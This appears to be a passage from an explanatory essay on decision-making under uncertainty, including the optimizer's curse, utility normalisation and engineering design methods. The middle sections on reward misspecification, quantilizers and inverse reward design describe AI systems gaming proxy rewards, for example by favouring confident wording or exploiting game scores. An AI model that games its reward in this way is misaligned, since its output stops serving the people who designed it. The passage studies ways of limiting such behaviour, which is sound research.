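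Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, therefore asks where the probabilities should come from. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates for many similar schemes have a variance of 20 and their errors have a variance of 4, the true values must have a variance of about 16. This is the idea behind *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. It requires enough comparable schemes to estimate the spread of true values, which a town comparing three walls does not have.

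Ben-Haim responds by applying the info-gap method from the last section to estimates of value. An option's robustness is the amount by which its estimate exceeds the lowest acceptable value, divided by the scale of its error. If the council needs a scheme worth at least 6, A's robustness is (10 − 6)/2 = 2 and B's is (14 − 6)/8 = 1, so A is preferable. If it needs at least 9, A's robustness falls to 0.5 and B's to 0.63, so B is preferable. The council needs no prior, but its choice depends on the minimum it sets. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also avoid a prior in *Inference on Winners*. The analyst can judge how far to trust the estimate for the option she selected by using their confidence intervals, which account for how she selected it.

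### Asking before acting

An expected utility maximiser can treat her uncertainty about utility much like any other uncertainty. Suppose an architect could improve a client's view by cutting down an old tree. She thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the client would value the change at +10, and a probability of 0.4 that he would value it at −12. If she leaves the tree, the value is 0. Cutting it down without asking is worth

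0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If the architect asks first and cuts it down only if he agrees, the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so asking is worth up to 4.8. If his answers reflect his real wishes only 80% of the time, the value of acting on his answer falls to 3.84, and asking is worth up to 2.64. If she had been 95% sure that he would be pleased, even a perfectly reliable answer would be worth only 0.6. Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers a maximiser's expected utility, also applies to evidence about what people want, as long as asking does no harm.

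If the architect cannot ask, she compares averages. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximising expected reward when the reward function is uncertain is the same as maximising the mean of the possible reward functions. She would therefore cut the tree down for an average gain of 1.2, just as she would for a certain gain of 1.2.

### The missing common scale

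The calculation assumes that the 10 and the −12 are in the same units, but they come from different utility functions, one for a client who would welcome the change and one for a client who would hate it. The axioms of expected utility don't fix the zero or the unit of either function. The choice of zero doesn't affect the decision, because adding a constant to every outcome in one function adds the same amount to the average of every option. The choice of unit can. If the architect doubles the second client's utilities, the −12 becomes −24, cutting down the tree is worth −3.6, and she should leave it alone unless she can ask. Neither client's preferences among his own options determine which unit she should use.

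The town has the same trouble if its treasurer gives equal probability to the two earlier views of harm, that it grows in proportion to a bill or with its square. At probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the first view favours Low and the second favours Medium. To average the two, he has to put them on one scale:

| Scale | Average harm, Low | Average harm, Medium | Better wall |
|---|---|---|---|
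| Bills in millions | 1,343 | 647 | Medium |
| Bills in billions | 0.0143 | 0.0171 | Low |
| Smallest and largest bills score 0 and 1 | 0.069 | 0.071 | Low |
| Best and worst walls score 0 and 1 | 0.19 | 0.08 | Medium |

Switching from millions to billions reverses the decision, because it divides the proportional harms by a thousand and the squared harms by a million. The methods in the last two rows avoid that absurdity. Both are reasonable ways to give the two functions equal weight, but they give different answers.

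To settle the matter, somebody has to make a comparison that neither function contains. The architect might judge that cutting down a tree the client loves would be about as bad as leaving one he hates. People make such judgements about friends all the time. It is harder to compare how much mistakes matter under different moral theories, but anyone who averages the theories has to do so.

### Objectives that leave something out

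Uncertainty about the utility function helps only if the agent has considered a function close to the right one. A town that judges flood defences only by its own flood bills might do no harm when it compares three familiar walls. But if a computer searches a million designs, the one with the lowest bills may send the floodwater into a nearby village.

Much of the recent work on this problem comes from artificial intelligence, where designers often train a system to maximise a numerical *reward* that stands in for what they want. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) separates the reward for an answer into two parts:

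r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

Here q measures whether people would really find the answer acceptable, s is a feature that earned good ratings without making answers more acceptable, and α is the weight on the real target.

Suppose α is 0.6. Half of a system's past answers were acceptable, with q = 1 and s = 0, so they earn 0.6. Another 49% were unacceptable and earn 0. The remaining 1% were unacceptable but confidently worded, with s = 2, and earn 0.8. The reward ranks a random acceptable answer above a random unacceptable one 98% of the time. But a system that always gives the answer with the highest reward will never give an acceptable one. The paper has its own small example, in which training reduces the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had seemed a good predictor.

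### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed limiting how hard a system optimises. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes her *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes more like a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

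The bound on harm follows in two steps. Concentrating all the probability on the top fraction q makes each action there at most 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose each action a also has a hidden cost c(a) of zero or more, which the utility function leaves out. Write D(a) for the action's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then

Σₐ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a)·c(a)

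The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. Suppose that one time in a thousand the town's engineers would choose a design that floods the village, at a hidden cost of 500, and that their other designs have no hidden cost. The expected hidden cost is then 0.5 for the engineers, at most 5 for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 50 for a 0.01-quantilizer, while a maximiser might choose the harmful design every time.

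The designer can use the bound to choose q. If the utilities of the engineers' designs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the top fraction q has an average utility of 100 − 50q. After the largest possible hidden cost, the guaranteed average is

100 − 50q − 0.5/q

This is highest at q = 0.1, where it is 90. It is 49.5 both at q = 0.01 and if the system simply imitates the engineers.

Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains why. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base distribution does, an adversary could place all the hidden cost on that action. An action that has no probability under the base distribution could have unlimited hidden cost.

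A quantilizer differs from Simon's satisficer, who takes the first option above her threshold. A satisficer with a very capable machine might build a maximiser, because that would reliably produce a good enough result. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to build one if its base distribution consists of human actions and people hardly ever build maximisers.

The guarantee depends on a base distribution that is already fairly safe and contains some good options. It also assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only make things worse, or at least that any hidden benefit is limited. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that without such a limit there is no guarantee. Suppose half of the engineers' designs have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden cost of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the stated utility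 ranks the harmful designs higher, a 0.5-quantilizer will choose only those. If the hidden losses are limited but the hidden benefits are not, either maximising or imitating has a better guarantee.

Repetition is another weakness. A system that quantilizes each of ten successive steps at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by quantilizing over complete policies, but she then needs a base distribution over policies.

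Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, using recordings of people playing them. In the first, a car had to escape from a valley, but the stated reward depended on how far right it was, so a maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In the second, a hopping robot had to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

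The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation of the human players with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball, one of the two games where imitation did better. The guarantee was therefore a poor guide to where the method would help, perhaps because the systems only approximated true quantilizers and learned from a limited number of recordings.

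### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is no lava and does not think to include lava in the reward function. A robot that takes that function literally may drive straight through the first lava it meets.

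*Inverse reward design* starts from the assumption that Alice chose a reward function that works well in the environment she had in mind. If w* is her true reward function, the probability that she writes down w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

where β is higher for a more competent designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w̃ to a probability distribution over w*. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests, so her reward function is no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

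Averaging over this uncertainty would just give the robot a mean value for lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it cautious by having it sample possible reward functions and choose the route with the best worst case. Where each utility scale has its zero doesn't affect how routes rank on average, but it can change which has the best worst case. Suppose route A is better than B by 5 under one reward function and worse by 1 under another. If the robot measures both routes against B, A's worst score is −1 and B's is 0, so it takes B. If it measures both against A, B's worst score is −5 and A's is 0, so it takes A. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing routes with typical behaviour in training.

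In simulated grid worlds, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They did so even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The method worked less well when Alice's reward depended on a program that first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes classified lava as the target. Alice was simulated, so the tests do not show what mistakes real designers make.

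Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward function works well in the situations she considered, that her errors were not systematic, and that the robot's prior includes something close to her true reward function. The last assumption is demanding. The original version could represent only reward functions that add up weighted features of the terrain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take other forms, if the robot has a prior over them and can update it. A cautious robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer about such things.

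More recent methods use related ideas but don't test either proposal directly. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a language model on how each answer's reward ranks among those of the original model's answers, instead of on the raw reward. When the training data are the original model's answers, one setting of a parameter β makes only the top 5% more likely, and a tenth of that setting makes only the top 1% more likely. The ideal result of this training never makes an answer more than about 1/β times as likely as before, so a bound like Taylor's applies. But the method is meant to improve training, and a high-ranking answer can still be harmful if the original model often gave harmful answers that scored well.

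*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead reduces the influence of the reward where it is likely to be wrong. This could preserve more of the benefit of optimisation than a uniform limit would, but the system has to detect where the stated reward is unreliable. A quantilizer does not need information about which actions have hidden harms, as long as people rarely choose those actions.

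## How far engineers and philosophers really divide

Billy Vaughn Koen, an engineer at the University of Texas, put the engineers' side as strongly as almost anyone. In *Discussion of the Method* (2003), he claimed that the engineering method and the use of heuristics are the same thing. The reference entry *Engineering Method* explains that he counts anything that gives plausible help in solving a problem as a heuristic, which would include the town engineer's "one metre above the record". According to SEBoK's *Systems Engineering Heuristics*, part of an online guide for systems engineers, Koen argued that heuristics are engineers' only guide because engineers can never know everything about how their work will interact with an uncertain world.

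Yet Koen also held that engineers use heuristics to bring about the *best* change their resources allow. He kept something like the philosopher's criterion and denied only that engineers have an infallible procedure for meeting it. An expected utility calculation with estimated probabilities is also a fallible aid, so it counts as a heuristic by his definition. That definition is too broad to separate the professions, since Koen even defined philosophy as "the study of the heuristic by heuristics" in his abstract for the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Workshop on Philosophy & Engineering* (2008).

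In *Rationality*, the first chapter of his book on satisficing for engineers and computer scientists, the engineer Wynn Stirling (2003) contrasts scientists, who analyse things that exist, with engineers, who create things that do not exist yet. Engineering is the younger academic discipline, and it adopted many methods that scientists had developed for analysis. In the town's case, a good model of the river predicts flood levels, but somebody still has to think of the walls. Stirling opens the chapter with a passage from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who describes the view that people should be rational enough to cope with life's problems but need not "go whole hog".

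### Engineers who maximise

Decision analysis developed partly in an engineering school. Ronald Howard named it in 1964, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering 'decision analysis'*. He joined Stanford's engineering faculty the following year. He also wrote standard works on dynamic programming and Markov processes, the mathematics behind the reservoir example, according to Stanford University's *Ronald Howard*. Hazelrigg and Saari, in *Toward a Theory of Systems Engineering*, mention an early application at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where an engineer used decision theory to plan the science for a Mars mission.

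George Hazelrigg, who ran the engineering design programme at the US National Science Foundation, went further than most philosophers would. In *Not So Subtle Subtleties Regarding Preferences* (2014), he maintained that deciding and optimising are the same thing, so an engineer needs an objective function that ranks every conceivable outcome exactly as she does. He thought that a genuine preference is always clear to the person who has it, so methods for eliciting preferences are at best superfluous. The treasurer who equated one gamble with two different bills is a problem for this view.

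Hazelrigg especially liked to criticise the common practice of scoring a design on several attributes and adding up the scores. Suppose aeroplane A scores 7 out of 10 on each of ten attributes. Aeroplane B scores 10 on nine of them and 0 for safety, because it crashes almost every time it flies. With equal weights, A's total is 70 and B's is 90. Most engineers would then require a minimum safety score, but Hazelrigg objected to that too, because the constraint, rather than the preference, then determines the design. Hazelrigg and Saari add that a constraint either leaves the optimum unchanged or makes the result worse.

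That is true if the objective function is right. If the engineer is using total scores, requiring a safety score of at least 5 leads her to choose A, which Hazelrigg himself thinks is better. A constraint can therefore repair a faulty objective. Hazelrigg's own remedy was to adopt a very simple objective, such as making more money, and put all the complexity into the model that predicts profit. This avoids B, since few people would buy it, but it counts passengers' lives only to the extent that deaths reduce profit.

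Expected utility theory allows many ways of combining attributes. *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design* reviews a long history of engineering applications and finds that nearly all of them use only two, adding or multiplying. Some engineers' complaints about utility functions are really about these two forms.

### A philosopher's case for thresholds

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel defended the thresholds that Hazelrigg rejects. In a paper for the same Royal Academy of Engineering workshop, he pointed out that designers have to serve values such as safety, sustainability, privacy and low cost, and usually have to give up some of one to get more of another. If the values have no common measure, there may be no best design. But moral obligations often require a minimum level of a value such as safety, and the designer may trade safety for savings only if the design still meets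 that minimum. The designer of a chemical plant can therefore meet the legal safety requirements and then make the plant as cheap as possible.

Suppose the law allows a chance of 1 in 1,000 that a plant will ever have a major leak, and the designer has three options:

| Plant | Cost | Chance of a major leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| B | 12 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 |

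Van de Poel's designer builds B. An expected cost minimiser builds B only if she estimates the harm of a leak at between 2 billion and about 8.9 billion. With a higher estimate she would build C, and with a lower one she would build A unless the law stopped her. The two designers may well agree in practice, but they disagree about whether a low enough estimate of the harm could justify A.

Van de Poel defended satisficing, but he did not think people may settle for less whenever they like. Against Michael Slote, he argued that someone who takes the lesser of two available options either has a reason for it, in which case it is not the lesser option all things considered, or is choosing irrationally. Satisficing makes sense as part of a wider aim, as when an engineer accepts an adequate component for the sake of the whole machine, or as a way to end an open-ended search, as it did for Simon's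 house seller. So at the widest level, van de Poel is closer to the maximisers than to Slote.

### The dispute over design methods

Hazelrigg's arguments started a long dispute among engineering design researchers. *Coherence and correspondence in engineering design* (Katsikopoulos, 2009) describes one of the disputed methods, which was developed by Stuart Pugh. A group of experts compares each design with a benchmark and records whether it is better, worse or about the same on each attribute. Pugh told them not to add up the results. Instead, the group uses poor marks to improve the design or think of a new one, then repeats the comparison with new benchmarks until one design is clearly best.

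In 1996 Hazelrigg used a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that such methods can go badly wrong. Arrow considered rules that combine several people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings and always gives a complete and transitive result.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
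- The order of two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

The voters could be engineers on a team or the criteria that a single engineer uses. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) reviews the argument about whether the theorem covers both. The philosopher Maarten Franssen held that it does, but the engineers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson held that it does not apply to criteria, because these nearly always follow a physical scale on which less is better, more is better or some target is best. On their view, the combinations of rankings that cause trouble need not arise.

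Gaertner replies with an example of four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | a | b | c | d |
| Power for its weight | c | b | d | a |
| Cost | d | a | b | c |

Each row is a sensible ranking on a physical scale. But a beats b on weight and cost, b beats d on weight and power-to-weight ratio, and d beats a on power-to-weight ratio and cost. An engineer who prefers whichever option wins on most criteria therefore has cyclic preferences, like the victim of the money pump.

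Clive Dym and colleagues recommended a chart of pairwise comparisons instead. It is equivalent to the *Borda count*, in which a design earns points for each design it beats. The chart avoids cycles by breaking Arrow's third condition. In this example, a and b get 5 points each, and c and d get 4. Dropping c from the list leaves a, b and d with 3 points each, so d now ties with a and b although nothing about those three designs has changed.

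The theorem is less damaging to engineers than it may seem, because it covers only rules that use rankings alone. An engineer who can judge how much extra cost a kilogram is worth has more information than the table contains, and can use it to combine the criteria. Hazelrigg could take this as support for using an objective function. But engineers who use Pugh's method may still choose good designs, since their discussions may bring out this kind of information.

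Hazelrigg drew a more radical conclusion about teams, that groups do not have preferences and decision theory applies only to individuals. By his standard, the town council has no utility function unless its members let one person decide. He suggested that organisations instead design incentives that lead people with different preferences towards a common goal.

### Consistent choices and successful designs

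Katsikopoulos thinks the two sides often talked past each other. He distinguishes *coherence*, the consistency of a person's judgements, from *correspondence*, their success in the world. Scott and Antonsson argued that if three designs have known stiffnesses, an engineer is not free to rank them in any order she likes. Franssen answered that preferences are mental and that the physical properties of a design do not determine them. Scott and Antonsson's argument is about correspondence and Franssen's is about coherence, so both could be correct.

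Some evidence suggests that a less coherent method can be more successful. Katsikopoulos cites a computer simulation in which Pugh's method led to higher profits than adding up weighted scores when the simulated designers could invent new designs, and did equally well when they could not. He also cites his work with Don Clausing, which drew on a report about American industry's decline against Japan and concluded that methods like Pugh's gave better products at lower cost. Neither study is conclusive. The simulation's result depends on how it represents creativity, and Japanese firms differed from American ones in many ways besides their design methods. Katsikopoulos also co-authored both studies.

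His claim is modest, however. He takes "coherence implies success" to mean that a coherent method beats an incoherent one by every measure of success, so a single exception refutes it. Defenders of expected utility could give up that principle and still say that coherence usually helps.

Hazelrigg and Saari set an equally severe test for their opponents. They describe the evidence for Pugh's method and several other popular ones as largely anecdotal, and hold that one relevant counterexample invalidates a method unless its users can state in advance where the method applies. Mathematicians treat a rule of arithmetic this way, but a manager choosing a method for next year's projects would also want to know how often the counterexample arises, how much harm it does, and whether her team could finish the better analysis before the deadline.

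### Philosophers who reject the standard theory

Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it faces challenges over infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Philosophers have developed rival theories in response to each challenge.

Isaac Levi, the philosopher whom Stirling quotes, used sets of probability functions, similar to the council's set of flood estimates. His agent first discards any option that is not best under at least one function in the set, and may then choose the remaining option whose worst outcome is least bad. The council would discard High, which maximin alone would select, and then choose Medium, whose largest bill is 90 million, over Low, whose largest bill is 210 million.

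Lara Buchak keeps precise probabilities but changes the formula. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, her *risk-weighted* expected utility is

u₁ + r(p₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and p₃ is the probability of getting u₃. The function r represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p².

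With the drier probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and utility equal to minus the bill in millions, the cautious town values Low at −210 + 0.95² × 160 + 0.8² × 40 = −40 and Medium at −90 + 0.95² × 60, or about −36. It therefore builds Medium, although Low has the higher expected utility, −26 against −33. An expected utility maximiser would choose Medium with these probabilities only if it regarded large bills as disproportionately bad, whereas Buchak's town can regard every million as equally bad and still dislike the spread of outcomes. A milder function, r(p) = p^1.3, also permits the usual choices in the Allais problem, even if utility is proportional to money.

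Not all of these dissenters move closer to engineering practice. Buchak's agent has a harder task than an expected utility maximiser, because it needs a risk function in addition to everything the maximiser needs. Levi's agent can use less precise probabilities. David Thorstad, who examined robust satisficing with Andreas Mogensen, comes closest to Simon and many engineers. He defends bounded rationality, the view that standards for rational thought should take account of the thinker's limits.

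### What control engineers use

Individual authors may not be typical of their professions, so it helps to know what engineers use in practice. In March 2018 the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked the members of its industry committee to rate the impact of various control methods. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *Industry engagement with control research* that 66 of the 77 members replied. According to IFAC, most of the committee worked in industry or had spent most of their careers there.

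| Method | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |

PID control, the simplest method, comes first. A PID controller reacts to errors and optimises nothing while it runs. But nearly two-thirds of the respondents also said that model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, had high impact. Only about a quarter said the same of robust control, which guards against the worst plant in a set. These engineers evidently have no general objection to optimising. That does not make them expected utility maximisers, since a predictive controller may optimise for a single forecast.

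The ratings measure reputation among a small group. Five of the 14 respondents with a background in aerospace (36%) gave robust control a high rating, compared with 9% of the 34 from process industries such as oil refining and chemicals. Samad and colleagues know of successful applications that companies have kept quiet, and suspect that many control engineers are unaware of them. The survey polled no philosophers and did not mention expected utility. A direct test would put the same decisions to members of both professions and ask them to justify their choices.

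Samad and colleagues explain why the same control method suits one industry and not another. Engineers build a controller for a single chemical reactor, whose output may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, so the owner can afford an on-site engineer to check and adjust it. A car maker installs one controller design in perhaps a hundred thousand vehicles and can change it only through a recall. Refineries and paper mills use predictive controllers, while commercial aircraft still use PID controllers, partly because certifying anything new takes so long. Yet aircraft engineers use advanced methods extensively to design and verify those simple controllers. They optimise before the flight, when they can check the result, and give the aircraft a procedure that is easier to certify.

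The survey is also some evidence of a divide within engineering. Engineers developed robust control, one of the major achievements of control theory, to deal with a practical problem, but most of the practitioners surveyed did not think it had had much effect. Samad and colleagues found that people from industry held most of the leading posts in a major society for control engineers in the 1960s and none from 2011 onwards. An academic control theorist may have more in common with a decision theorist than with the engineer who runs a refinery.

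### Explaining the difference

Part of the apparent disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Hazelrigg and Saari illustrate the difference with addition, where studying how children learn to add is different from studying which rules give correct results. Koen was mostly describing how engineers work, whereas a philosopher who defends the independence axiom is asking what consistency requires. Hazelrigg, an engineer, asks the same question as the philosopher and gives the same answer.

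Gaertner describes a parallel between choosing designs and choosing scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn suggested that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that scientists who accept all five criteria can still disagree about which theory is best. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha treated Kuhn's criteria as voters and applied Arrow's theorem to them. Other philosophers replied that some combinations of rankings do not occur, or turned to the Borda count, much as engineers had done when choosing designs. Gaertner found no sign that either group had read the other, so they seem to have reached the same positions because they had the same problem.

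Engineers do get one kind of evidence that philosophers lack. Koen observes in *Discussion of the Method* that we confirm the engineering method every time we cross a bridge or turn on the lights. A bridge's collapse shows that something was wrong, although its survival does not prove that the designers chose well, since a cheaper bridge might have stood too. Philosophers get no comparable warning when they adopt a bad axiom. If this feedback is what allows engineers to manage without explicit probabilities, we would expect them to rely more on risk calculations where failures are too harmful to be an acceptable way to learn. Nuclear regulators and NASA eventually moved in that direction, though NASA did so only after losing a shuttle.

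The long-run argument for expected utility applies to repeated choices, but engineers need the formula least for those, because they can try several rules and compare the average results. The case for calculating is therefore strongest for large, single decisions, where defenders of the theory have to rely on its axioms instead.

Standards make engineers' behaviour a poor guide to their beliefs. Van de Poel notes that laws and technical codes set many of the thresholds designers use. An engineer may be convinced that a thinner beam would have a higher expected utility and still follow the code, because departing from it could delay approval and leave her liable if the beam failed. She might even be maximising her own expected utility by following it.

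The need to justify a choice to other people can favour either approach. Katsikopoulos suggests that utility theory may help a decision-maker to account for her choice, whereas experts using Pugh's method rely more on intuition. But an inspector can measure a wall against a required height, and he has no comparable way to check the mayor's probabilities. A fixed standard therefore makes it easier to show that an engineer has done her duty.
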